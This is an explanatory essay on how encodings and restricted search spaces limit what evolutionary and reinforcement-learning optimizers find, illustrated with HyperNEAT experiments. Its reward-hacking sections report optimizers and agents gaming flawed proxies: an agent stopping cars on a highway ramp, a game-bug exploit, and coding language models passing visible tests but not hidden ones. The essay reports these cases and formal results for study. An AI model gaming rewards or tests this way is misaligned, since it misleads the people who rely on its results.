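# How Encodings and Restricted Search Spaces Define What an Optimizer Can Find

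## What an encoding is and how it limits the answers a search can give

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem in roughly the way a breeder improves a line of horses. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, scores each of them, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle over many generations. Engineers have used the method to design lenses, robots and computer programs. The result depends on both the scoring and the encoding, which is the format in which the computer stores a candidate. An encoding that can describe only wheeled vehicles will never produce a walking machine, even if walking would score highly. The designer chooses the encoding before the search begins, and that choice limits which solutions the search can find.

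### From genotype to score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who run evolutionary searches, describes evolution as occurring wherever replication, variation and selection are all present. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure. Variation means randomly altering some of its elements (mutation), and often also mixing the elements of two parents (recombination). Selection in engineering work usually relies on a fitness function, an automatic score that determines which candidates the algorithm keeps and copies. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls.

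The genotype is the data structure that the algorithm copies and alters. The computer builds the phenotype from it, such as a robot, a circuit or a program, and scores the phenotype. The encoding, which many authors call the representation or the genotype-phenotype map, is the rule that turns a genotype into a phenotype. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015), an introduction for biologists, gives an example in which the genotype is the ten-bit string 1001111110. The encoding reads the first five bits as one binary number and the last five as another, so the phenotype is the pair (19, 30).

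The fitness of a genotype g is f(m(g)), where m is the encoding and f is the score on phenotypes. Mutation changes g, but the score depends only on m(g). Two searches with the same f and different encodings can therefore behave quite differently. *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes* (2018) makes the general point that the performance of local search depends on the structure of the search space as well as on the fitness function.

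### What an encoding excludes, makes common and puts close together

In the example, no ten-bit string decodes to a pair containing 40, because the largest number five bits can represent is 31. If the best answer to the problem is (19, 40), the search will not find it, regardless of population size or number of generations. The search space is the set of all phenotypes that an encoding can produce, which here is 1,024 pairs. Using a sixth bit for each number would make the search space four times as large and include (19, 40).

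Exclusion of this kind is the only hard limit that an encoding sets. Its other effects change the odds.

One of them comes from the number of genotypes that lead to each phenotype. In the ten-bit example every pair has exactly one genotype, but that evenness is unusual. Suppose instead that each bit moves a walker one step left or right, and the phenotype is where the walker ends up. Of the 1,024 genotypes, 252 end at the starting point and only one ends ten steps to the right. The encoding can produce both results, but a random genotype is 252 times as likely to end at the starting point.

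Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out what this unevenness does to an evolving population. They define the frequency of a phenotype p as F = N_p / N_G, the share of all genotypes that produce it. The quantity that matters during a run is φ, the chance that a single random mutation turns a genotype for the present phenotype into a genotype for p. In a diverse population the median wait until p first appears is about

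T ≈ ln 2 / (N · L · μ · φ)

generations, where N is the population size, L the length of the genotype and μ the mutation rate per letter. In less diverse populations other quantities can take the place of N, but the wait stays inversely proportional to φ. In their simplified model φ is nearly equal to F, so a phenotype with a thousandth of the genotypes takes about a thousand times as long to turn up.

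They then tested this on RNA, a chain molecule whose sequence, written in four letters, determines the shape it folds into. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of length 20, and they fold into only 11,219 shapes. A simulated population that started on one common shape found the most frequent alternatives in about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, it had missed over 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could produce from some sequence for its own shape. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of these would take more than ten trillion generations.

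A common phenotype can also evolve instead of a fitter, rarer one. In a smaller RNA system, a population could reach two improvements, one produced by 6.7 per cent of mutations and the other by 0.15 per cent. The common improvement was much more likely to take over, even where the rare one was much fitter, because it usually arrived and spread first. At high mutation rates, though, the population found the rare one fairly regularly, so a designer cannot rely on rarity to guarantee that a phenotype will never appear.

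The most common outputs tend to be simple, meaning that they have short descriptions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) describes a bound under which complex outputs are rare. The bound holds where inputs far outnumber outputs and the map from inputs to outputs is itself simple, and it works well for RNA folding, systems of differential equations and a model of financial trading.

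Common phenotypes can still be good ones. Lehman and colleagues include an account by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, who evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution, which steers by delicate corrections, occupies a tiny part of the genetic space, while solutions that spin the robot towards the light occupy an extremely large part. The search often returned spinning robots, which looked inefficient but coped better with high motor speeds and with differences between individual robots.

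An encoding also determines which phenotypes lie next to each other. It has strong locality when a small change in the genotype makes a small change in the phenotype. Sendhoff and Kreutz (1997), in *A condition for the genotype-phenotype mapping*, call this property causality and require it because, if every mutation produced something unrelated to its parent, mutating a good parent would be no better than guessing.

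In standard binary, fifteen is 01111 and sixteen is 10000, so two adjacent numbers lie five bit-flips apart. Gray code assigns the strings so that successive numbers always differ in one bit, which makes fifteen 01000 and sixteen 11000. Gray code often does better in tests, and the usual explanation has been its locality, one of three properties (with redundancy and scaling) that Rothlauf uses to analyse encodings in *Representations for Genetic and Evolutionary Algorithms*. But Shastri and Frachtenberg, in *An analysis of the locality of binary representations*, proved that a random bit-flip changes the number by the same average amount under both codes, (2^ℓ − 1)/ℓ for strings of ℓ bits, or 6.2 for five bits. Gray code keeps neighbouring numbers one flip apart, but other flips can change the number a lot. For example, flipping the first bit of 00000 changes the number from 0 to 31. Gray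 code still did better when they repeated three earlier experiments, so average locality cannot be the reason.

The practical advice to prefer high locality still holds in a weaker form. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), an engineering study that had to choose encodings for flood defences, treats the role of locality as unresolved but high locality as more reliable on average. Locality depends on both the encoding and the mutation rule, so replacing single bit-flips with another mutation changes which candidates are close to each other without changing the search space.

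### Absurd solutions inside the search space

An exploit is a candidate that scores well in a way the designer would reject. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for examples to the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, so they are good evidence that exploits happen, but they are poor evidence of how often because the editors picked them for surprise. Many result from a faulty score or a simulator bug. In several, the search space also contained something that no one would have thought to forbid.

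In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row on a board of unlimited size. Most students submitted programs that looked ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network, shaped by an evolutionary algorithm, that took in the board and returned the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential activation function so that it could name a wide range of squares. The search found that immediately playing an extremely distant move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

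A small signal is enough to make the board very large. An exponential unit that receives a signal of 10 outputs about 22,000. A program that stores every square of a board 22,000 squares on each side needs room for about 485 million squares, and a signal of 20 makes each side 485 million squares long.

If the student had capped each coordinate at 50 squares either side of the centre, the network could have chosen only 10,201 squares. That would have removed the exploit without anyone needing to know how the other programs handled memory. But squares beyond the cap are legal on an unlimited board, and an opponent who noticed the cap could have built a line of five there that the network could not block. A more careful encoding would represent each move as an offset of up to four squares from a stone already on the board. Every move that completes or blocks a line of five lies within that distance,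 and the board can grow by only four squares in any direction per move. This encoding still excludes some legal play, such as starting a second group of stones far from the first, but the loss is much smaller.

The lens in the collection was evolved for a problem set to experts for the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. As Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN* recounts, the organisers asked for the best lens with a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees, using four elements of a single type of glass. The top five of the 44 designs submitted were essentially the same, which led people to suspect that they were the best possible. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) presented an evolved design that focused light into a blur spot 23 per cent smaller than that of the best human entry, but was 23 metres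 long. Lehman and colleagues report that one element was more than 20 metres thick and put the improvement at a factor of two, far above the figure in the slides by Gagné's team.

The evolved lens was longer than a bus, but it broke no rule because the contest set no limit on length. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which presents a different solution, notes that the problem did not require a practical one. The rules did exclude designs that combine lenses with mirrors, although a solution that ignored this rule did significantly better.

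Size limits also do not ensure that an evolved lens will perform well once it is manufactured. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) gave a similar search a real imaging problem in which the whole system had to be under 44 mm long and each element under 30 mm across. The evolved lens met the specification, and its design had a blur spot about half the size of the one in a lens designed by human experts. The team then simulated twenty manufactured copies of each design with ordinary workshop errors. On average, the blur grew by 300 per cent for the expert lens and 850 per cent for the evolved lens, which lost its advantage. The team had not given the search a measure of sensitivity to manufacturing errors. The human designer had used experience to reject fragile shapes, and Thibault and colleagues concede that such judgement is hard to quantify.

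William Punch ran into the same gap when he worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms to score the candidates. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the next run produced arrangements that had excellent energies but violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

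### Changing the score or changing what can be expressed

A designer who finds an exploit can change the score so that the bad candidate no longer wins, or change the encoding so that it cannot arise. Punch's partners changed the score, as did Karl Sims. His simulated creatures had earned high marks for speed by growing tall and falling over, so he let them settle before he began to measure. Lehman and colleagues mention both remedies in automatic program repair, where updating the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually stopped the cheating.

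A better score leaves the search space whole. If the tournament had not counted a crash as a win, the distant move would have lost its value while the network could still have played on every square. That change would also have removed the reward for every other way of crashing an opponent, including ones nobody had discovered, whereas the capped output prevents only crashes caused by distant squares. But a better score helps only where it measures the right thing. In the carbon search, people corrected the score one flaw at a time, and each patch fixed the last absurd result without preventing the next.

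A restriction on what the encoding can express holds even when the score is wrong. If Punch's encoding had kept atoms a minimum distance apart, the search could not have returned superposed atoms, whatever the errors in the energy model. The restriction might not have prevented the second violation. It would also have excluded any real structure with bonds shorter than that minimum, and the results would not have shown the loss, because a candidate outside the search space is never scored. An exploit does appear in the results, where a person can see it and object.

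Any restriction on an automated search involves the same tradeoff, whether it is a grammar for programs, a kit of robot parts or a list of permitted moves. Evaluating a restriction means asking which exploits it removes, which good solutions it removes with them, and how thoroughly anyone has measured both effects.

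## When a smaller set of candidates makes a flawed score safe

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical theory of when removing candidates makes a bad score harmless. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state of the environment. Training searches among policies much as an evolutionary algorithm searches among phenotypes, so the search space is the set of policies that training can reach.

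The true reward measures what the designer wants. Designers often cannot compute it, so they train on a proxy reward, which serves as a fitness function. The value of a policy, J, is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Each policy has two values, J_proxy under the proxy reward and J_true under the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

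J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Moving from π to π′ would then raise the proxy score but lower the true score. The proxy is unhackable over a set that contains no such pair. A tie on either score does not count as hacking. Because hackability is defined relative to a set, a proxy can be hackable over a large set and unhackable over part of it.

### A choice among four candidates

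The definition depends only on how the two scores rank the candidates, so it also applies to lenses, circuits and programs. Suppose a search chooses among four candidates whose proxy and true scores are A (8, 10), B (5, 6), C (9, 1) and D (8.5, 12).

| Candidates in the set | Search returns | Proxy score | True score | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B, C | C | 9 | 1 | Yes |
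| A, B, D | D | 8.5 | 12 | No |
| A, B | A | 8 | 10 | No |

C is the exploit because it has the highest proxy score and the lowest true score of the four candidates. With C removed, both scores rank D first, A second and B third, so the search returns D, the best candidate. If the designer removes D as well, the search returns A, whose true score is 2 points lower than D's. A still scores 9 points higher than C, which the search returns when nothing is removed.

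A designer can rarely exclude just one candidate. An encoding excludes every candidate that has some feature, so if C and D share that feature, it excludes both. Excluding both is better than keeping both if the search is strong enough to find C. If the search is weaker and would have stopped at D, excluding both loses 2 points with no benefit.

A restriction can also make a harmless flaw harmful. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for each room it cleans. The true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for every room. The proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 against 1 for the kitchen alone, although the kitchen has the higher true reward (3 against 2.5). If the robot can clean the whole house, it will, and the flaw does no damage. If its battery allowed only the attic and bedroom or the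 kitchen alone, it would choose the attic and bedroom and lose half a point of true reward. If the kitchen's true reward were 2, the proxy would be unhackable.

### Why shrinking a continuous space is not enough

Skalse and colleagues proved that the proxy stays hackable over most continuous sets, however small. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. Suppose the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that around some policy in the set, every slight change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or be trivial, giving every policy the same value. (The only other case is a trivial true reward, with nothing at stake.)

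The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies because that set contains an open region. It also applies to the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best, and to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Skalse's online summary, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the set of policies close to a given base policy.

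The proof depends on value being linear. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, its value is

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

the sum over all states and actions of reward times visit count. Inside an open region, a policy can change its visit counts slightly in every direction that the environment permits. Take two quantities x and y that can vary independently, a proxy of 2x + y and a true reward of x + 2y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. A step a thousandth as large has the same effect in miniature. Such a step exists at every interior point unless the two rewards weight x and y in the same proportions, and then they rank every policy alike. The weights are the same everywhere, so agreement in one small region means agreement across the whole space.

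Shrinking the space reduces the damage. If the region is a thousandth as wide, the largest possible loss within it is a thousandth as large. The theorem covers only whether hacking is possible, but a designer may accept hacking if the loss is small.

Whether a flawed score is safe can depend more on how an encoding ties quantities together than on how it limits their size. If the encoding forces x and y to rise and fall by the same amount, both scores change by 3 per unit and never disagree. If it forces y to fall by the same amount that x rises, they disagree at every step. Neither set of candidates contains an open region, and Skalse and colleagues do not solve the general case for infinite sets like these.

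The theorem also does not apply to every kind of score. Skalse's summary gives the example of max(0, x), which is flat below zero and then rises, and tanh(x), which rises everywhere. Neither function ever rises while the other falls, yet they do not rank all numbers the same way. A fitness function that is not an average sum of rewards, such as the size of a lens's blur spot, may therefore have useful unhackable proxies even over a continuous space.

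### When a finite list helps

When an optimizer can choose only from a finite set of policies, a small change that would raise the proxy and lower the true reward may produce a policy outside the set. The deterministic policies of a finite environment, which always take the same action in the same state, are one such set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

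The proof gradually turns the true reward into its own negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. At some point the order of two policies must reverse, and they must tie before it does. The reward function at the first tie is the required proxy, because it ties policies that the true reward ranks differently but reverses no pair. In the list A, B, D, such a proxy might give A and D the same score. It would be unhackable, but the search could return A and lose 2 points.

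*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and the original theorem fails in that case. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can keep that ranking, which makes the two rewards equivalent, rank the policies equally, which makes the proxy trivial, or reverse the ranking, which is hacking.

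The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the proxy a designer already has may still be unsafe. Skalse considers the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", since the safe proxy is a slightly altered copy of the true reward. A finite list of policies helps a designer when somebody can compare the proxy with the true reward on each one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a list of just two, the policy trained on a repaired proxy and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable over them. This means only that the proxy does not rank the worse of the two higher, and other policies might still exploit the proxy.

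A list also stops being finite if the search can mix its members. Suppose that, besides A, B and D, the search can return a policy that follows D four times out of five and B otherwise. Its average scores are 7.8 on the proxy and 10.8 on the true reward. Switching from this mixture to A raises the proxy to 8 and lowers the true reward to 10, so the proxy is hackable again. Yet D still scores highest on both measures, so a search that finds the maximum will still return it. This is why, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, a designer who knows that a pair of rewards is hackable still can't tell whether the resulting policy will be good or bad. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts reversals that are very unlikely to occur in training.

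Restricting the set of candidates protects less reliably against errors in a simulator than against errors in a score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to simulators, checking whether the simulator and the real environment rank any two policies in opposite orders. For policy sets that contain an open region, the result is much the same as for rewards. For finite sets, a counterexample shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy do not guarantee a safe simulator whose ranking differs from the real environment's. The argument by gradual change fails because a policy's value is not linear in the simulator's transition probabilities. The paper instead allows some error and derives how far ahead an agent can plan without exceeding that tolerance.

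### Measuring what happens as the set grows

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic experiment on how often reward hacking occurs. It defines an agent's optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to it, which depends on the size of its neural network, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. A small network or a coarse set of actions therefore restricts the search.

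Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated environments: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some substituted one measure for another, and one covered only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, with a qualitative change in behaviour at some network size, which they call a phase transition.

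In one traffic case, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some passengers were stuck.

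The test of action precision also used a traffic environment, with a network of fixed size. The agent chose each car's acceleration, and Pan and colleagues rounded it to the nearest multiple of a step ε. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. Coarse rounding thus avoided some of the harm with almost no loss of proxy reward. The test covered one environment and only a flawed score, so it doesn't show how much the same rounding would reduce the performance of an agent with an accurate score.

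Rounding actions also leaves infinitely many policies, because an agent with ten possible accelerations can still vary the probability of each one continuously. The theorem on open regions assumes a finite number of actions, so it still applies. Coarse actions can make hacking less damaging without making the proxy unhackable.

In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Extra capability did no harm there. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, though, earned a high proxy reward through a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game runs on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates failures of this kind, which call for fixing or constraining the environment, from failures of the reward itself, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy.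 The stranded cars were a failure of the reward and needed a better score.

*SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, found a different trend with capability. It compares language models that write software, giving them one set of tests and holding back another. Nearly all the models, strong and weak, came close to full marks on the visible tests. The more capable models did better on the hidden tests, so their hacking gap was smaller, though it never reached zero. These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues because the networks they enlarged learned only from the proxy, whereas a stronger language model is also better at inferring what the specification intends.

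*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from theory. It assumes that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation covers only some of them. Each new tool multiplies the combinations an agent can use, and so the dimensions of quality, while evaluation effort grows at most linearly with the number of tools. The share of quality that evaluation covers therefore shrinks towards zero. The argument relies on five axioms, which real agents and tests may not satisfy.

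### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies with a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving, instead of requiring the proxy and true rewards to agree on every pair of policies. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. Average speed correlates with the true reward in ordinary traffic, but not once cars start to block the ramp. Pan and colleagues had also found that most of their proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even when hacking occurred.

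Laidlaw and colleagues leave every policy available but subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions than the base policy does. They prove that the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. Training with this penalty gave better true reward in every environment tested, including Pan's traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. The usual penalty, which applies only to differences in the choice of action, was hard to tune in some of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the idea by training a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

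A policy's distance from a trusted one is still an unreliable sign of danger. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why distance from the base policy can mislead. If one set of policies contains another, the proxy's worst overestimate on the larger set is at least as great, because the larger set includes every policy in the smaller one. No such rule holds for distance. In one of Wahi's examples, with three possible outputs, the worst overestimate is 0.33 for a set that strays far from the base policy and 0.4 for a set that stays much closer, because the closer set's small change favours the output that the proxy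 overrates.

In a second example, calculated exactly for five possible outputs, the same limit helped in one case and hurt in another. The limited method could shift probabilities only along one fixed direction and by a bounded amount. The base policy had a true reward of 0.309. When the proxy overrated two outputs that the base policy rarely produced, the limited method raised the true reward to 0.603, whereas drawing thousands of outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score pushed it towards 0.1. When the proxy instead overrated the output that the base policy produced half the time, the limited method lowered the true reward to 0.042.

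## Direct and generative encodings and the pull toward regular solutions

Designers can shift the odds of a search without excluding any candidate by replacing a direct encoding, in which each gene describes one part of the phenotype, with a generative encoding, in which one gene shapes many parts. Generative encodings are modeled on biology. Clune (2010), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology*, notes that about 25,000 genes encode the trillions of parts in a human body. With so few genes for so many parts, the body must reuse genes, which produces repeated patterns.

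### Tables with matching legs

Suppose a search is designing a table, and a direct encoding gives each of the four legs its own gene for length. A taller table stands level only if all four legs grow by the same amount. If mutation makes the right change to any given leg in one offspring out of 100, it makes the right change to all four in one out of 100 million. A generative encoding can store one description of a leg with an instruction to use it four times. One mutation to the length in that description then produces a taller table that still stands level.

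In *The advantages of generative grammatical encodings for physical design*, Hornby and Pollack (2001) evolved tables with a generative encoding based on Lindenmayer systems, which are sets of rules that repeatedly replace each symbol in a string with other symbols until the string is a list of building instructions. If one rule replaces the symbol for a leg with three stacked blocks, changing that rule to four blocks lengthens every leg.

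Hornby (2004), in *Functional Scalability through Generative Representations*, compared a generative and a nongenerative encoding on a table design problem. The generative encoding produced fitter and more regular tables and better captured the dependency between the heights of the legs. It also produced a wider range of designs, so an encoding that favors repetition can still give varied results.

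But repetition helps when designing a table. Clune found that every earlier comparison of this kind had used either a highly regular problem or one whose regularity nobody had specified. These comparisons could not show how much the bias toward regularity hurts on problems that need irregular solutions. He also lists two drawbacks of rewriting rules. A slight change to a rule can transform the whole phenotype (poor locality), and the results tend to be too repetitive.

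### How HyperNEAT builds a network from coordinates

In his own tests, Clune used HyperNEAT, a generative encoding for neural networks that dates from 2007. A neural network passes signals from input nodes to output nodes along links, and each link multiplies its signal by a number, the weight. HyperNEAT's genotype is a second, smaller network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), rather than a list of these weights. The CPPN's nodes are mathematical functions such as a sine, a bell curve or a straight line.

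1. The experimenter gives every node of the large network a position, for example on a grid of inputs and a grid of outputs.
2. The computer takes one input node, at (x₁, y₁), and one output node, at (x₂, y₂), and feeds the four coordinates and a constant into the CPPN.
3. The CPPN returns a number, which becomes the weight of the link between those two nodes. A number between −0.1 and 0.1 removes the link.
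4. The computer repeats this for every pair of nodes, then scores the finished network on the task.

Evolution acts only on the CPPN. It starts small, and mutations adjust its internal connections or add new functions to it.

A CPPN that computes exp(−(x₂ − x₁)²) gives every input node its strongest links to the output nodes in its own column, and the links weaken equally to the left and right. With 7 × 7 input and output grids, this one formula sets 2,401 weights. Passing the difference x₂ − x₁ through a sine first would make the pattern repeat across the grid. Mutating a single number in the formula widens or narrows the pattern at all 49 inputs together. Symmetry and repetition are easy to produce under this encoding, but changing one weight and leaving the other 2,400 alone is much harder, because the CPPN has to acquire functions that single out one pair of nodes.

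Clune's main control was FT-NEAT (fixed-topology NEAT), which evolves a network with the same nodes but gives each weight its own gene. It shares HyperNEAT's other machinery, including how it recombines parents and preserves diversity. Clune thinks HyperNEAT should in theory be able to make any exception a problem requires. The two methods therefore differ mainly in which networks they make easy to find, so comparing them isolates the effect of that bias fairly well.

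### Lowering the regularity of a problem

Clune designed two artificial problems whose regularity he could adjust. In Target Weights, the search has to reproduce a given set of weights. Grids of 3 × 3 input and output nodes make 81 links. He set a share of the 81 target weights to one common value and drew the others at random, raising the share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten runs at each step. A candidate's fitness was 2 to the power E, where

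E = Σ (6 − |Pᵢ − Tᵢ|).

Here Pᵢ is a weight in the candidate, Tᵢ is its target, and 6 is the largest error possible on one weight. Each weight contributes separately, so the best value for one never depends on the others.

FT-NEAT performed equally well at every level of regularity. HyperNEAT performed better as more weights shared a value, and after 100 generations it was ahead wherever at least 60 per cent of them did. By generation 1,000, FT-NEAT was ahead everywhere except at 90 per cent, where the two tied, and at 100 per cent, where HyperNEAT kept its lead. At 90 per cent, HyperNEAT found the shared value within a few generations and then made almost no progress for hundreds more, because it could not fit the eight or so weights that differed.

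Bit Mirroring is harder, since wrong links interfere with right ones. Each input node receives 1 or −1, and its target output node has to return the same value. The correct network links each input only to its target, with a positive weight, so a 7 × 7 grid needs just 49 of the 2,401 possible links. HyperNEAT solved this perfectly in eight runs out of ten when each target lay in the same row and column as its input. Its score fell quickly as Clune scattered the targets, first across columns and then across rows. Partial regularity helped only if it covered at least 60 per cent of the targets.

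HyperNEAT still beat FT-NEAT at every level on this grid except one, where the difference was not significant. Even with random targets, every input needs the same pattern of one link on and the rest off, and HyperNEAT could exploit that. On smaller grids the pattern repeats fewer times, and HyperNEAT's performance dropped to FT-NEAT's level and then below it. The trend reversed on the smallest grid, for reasons Clune could not identify. *How a Generative Encoding Fares as Problem-Regularity Decreases* (Clune, Ofria and Pennock, 2008) had already reported the overall decline and noted that it was not linear.

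Clune found it hard to invent a problem irregular enough to favour the direct encoding. He takes this to suggest that generative encodings will do better on most difficult real problems, which contain many kinds of regularity. His own results leave room for doubt, since HyperNEAT gained nothing from a regularity that covered only half the cases.

### Four legs that move together

The more realistic test was a simulated four-legged robot, with three joints per leg, that had to learn to run. The network took as input the joint angles, the contact of each foot with the ground, the tilt of the body and a sine wave that made rhythmic movement easier, and it returned a target angle for each of the twelve joints. The network had 800 possible links. The score grew as 2^(d²), where d was the distance the robot covered in six simulated seconds.

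To make the problem less regular, Clune made some joints faulty, so that each missed its target angle by a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction. He tested 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints, running 50 searches at each setting with each of HyperNEAT, FT-NEAT and NEAT, a direct encoding that can also add nodes.

With zero or one faulty joint, HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings. With four, it no longer had a significant lead over both. It fell significantly behind FT-NEAT with eight and significantly behind NEAT with twelve. The direct encodings also did worse with more faults, though their performance fell less. Clune attributes their decline to many of their weights having drifted to the maximum or minimum allowed value. This accidentally gave different legs similar weights, while a faulty joint needs a value in between.

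The gaits differed more than the scores. Clune watched the best robot from each run on the version with no faults. All 50 HyperNEAT robots ran in a coordinated way. Most either bounded with all four legs in unison or moved three legs together and the fourth in opposition, much like a gallop. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped over their own legs or cartwheeled until they fell, although a few of the best were well coordinated. Clune's judgement of the videos was subjective, but measured joint angles and a compression test supported it. Files with more repetition compress more, and a standard compression program saved an average of 4,488 bytes on each HyperNEAT network and 3,349 on each FT-NEAT network.

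Clune then removed the six-second limit and let the robots run until they fell. Only the HyperNEAT gaits lasted, on average, longer than the six seconds used during evolution. The score had counted only the distance covered before a trial ended, so a gait that ended in a fall could still score well. HyperNEAT's bias toward repeated movement steered the search away from such gaits, because a cycle that works once is more likely to keep working than a series of unrelated lunges.

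Clune also compared offspring with their parents in more than a million cases for each method. Of the HyperNEAT offspring, 5.8 per cent were more than twenty times as fit as their parents, compared with 0.35 per cent for FT-NEAT and 0.21 per cent for NEAT. Because the score is exponential, a twentyfold gain can reflect a modest increase in distance, such as from 5 units to about 5.4. HyperNEAT also produced more severe losses, and Clune warns that many of the large gains may be recoveries from a mutation that had crippled the parent.

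### How the order of the legs changes the gaits

In HyperNEAT, the experimenter has to choose a position for every node. Each leg had its own row in the robot's network, so ordering the rows meant choosing which legs to treat as neighbours. Clune tried four orders, with 50 runs each.

All four gaits in which the legs on each side moved together evolved under the one order that listed both left legs and then both right legs. All seven gaits in which the front legs moved together and the back legs moved together evolved under the two orders that listed the front legs first. A fourth order placed diagonally opposite legs next to each other to encourage a trot, but no trot evolved. In 25 gaits, one leg moved differently from the other three, and in 23 of these that leg was last in the order. A CPPN can separate the last row from the rest with one cut, but it needs two to separate a row in the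 middle.

These numbers are small because under every order the large majority of gaits moved all four legs in unison. Both orders that listed the front legs first also scored lower than Clune's original order. Moving the sensors for body tilt and the sine wave from an extra column to an extra row lowered the score by 9.7 per cent. Sensible layouts outscored layouts with randomly placed nodes by between 11.7 and 18.6 per cent, depending on the number of dimensions, but HyperNEAT with a random layout still outscored FT-NEAT.

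Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, present this sensitivity as an opportunity for the designer to add knowledge and preferences to the search. But it also affects the search when the designer has no preference, since even an arbitrary ordering of the legs makes some gaits more likely than others.

### Adding the exceptions afterwards

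If HyperNEAT has trouble with exceptions to a pattern, a direct encoding could add them afterward. Clune's HybrID ("hybridization of indirect and direct encodings") runs HyperNEAT for a fixed number of generations, then copies every weight of every network in the population into an FT-NEAT genotype, where each weight can change independently.

On the robot, with the switch halfway through 1,000 generations, HybrID improved on HyperNEAT by 5 per cent with no faulty joints, 10 per cent with one, 27 per cent with four, 64 per cent with eight and 44 per cent with twelve. The gains were significant with four or more faulty joints. HybrID also beat both direct encodings at every level, so its gains on irregular problems cannot be explained by direct encoding alone. On Target Weights, it outperformed both parent methods at generation 250 when 70 to 90 per cent of the weights were the same. On Bit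 Mirroring, it tied with HyperNEAT on the most regular versions and improved on it most on those of intermediate regularity.

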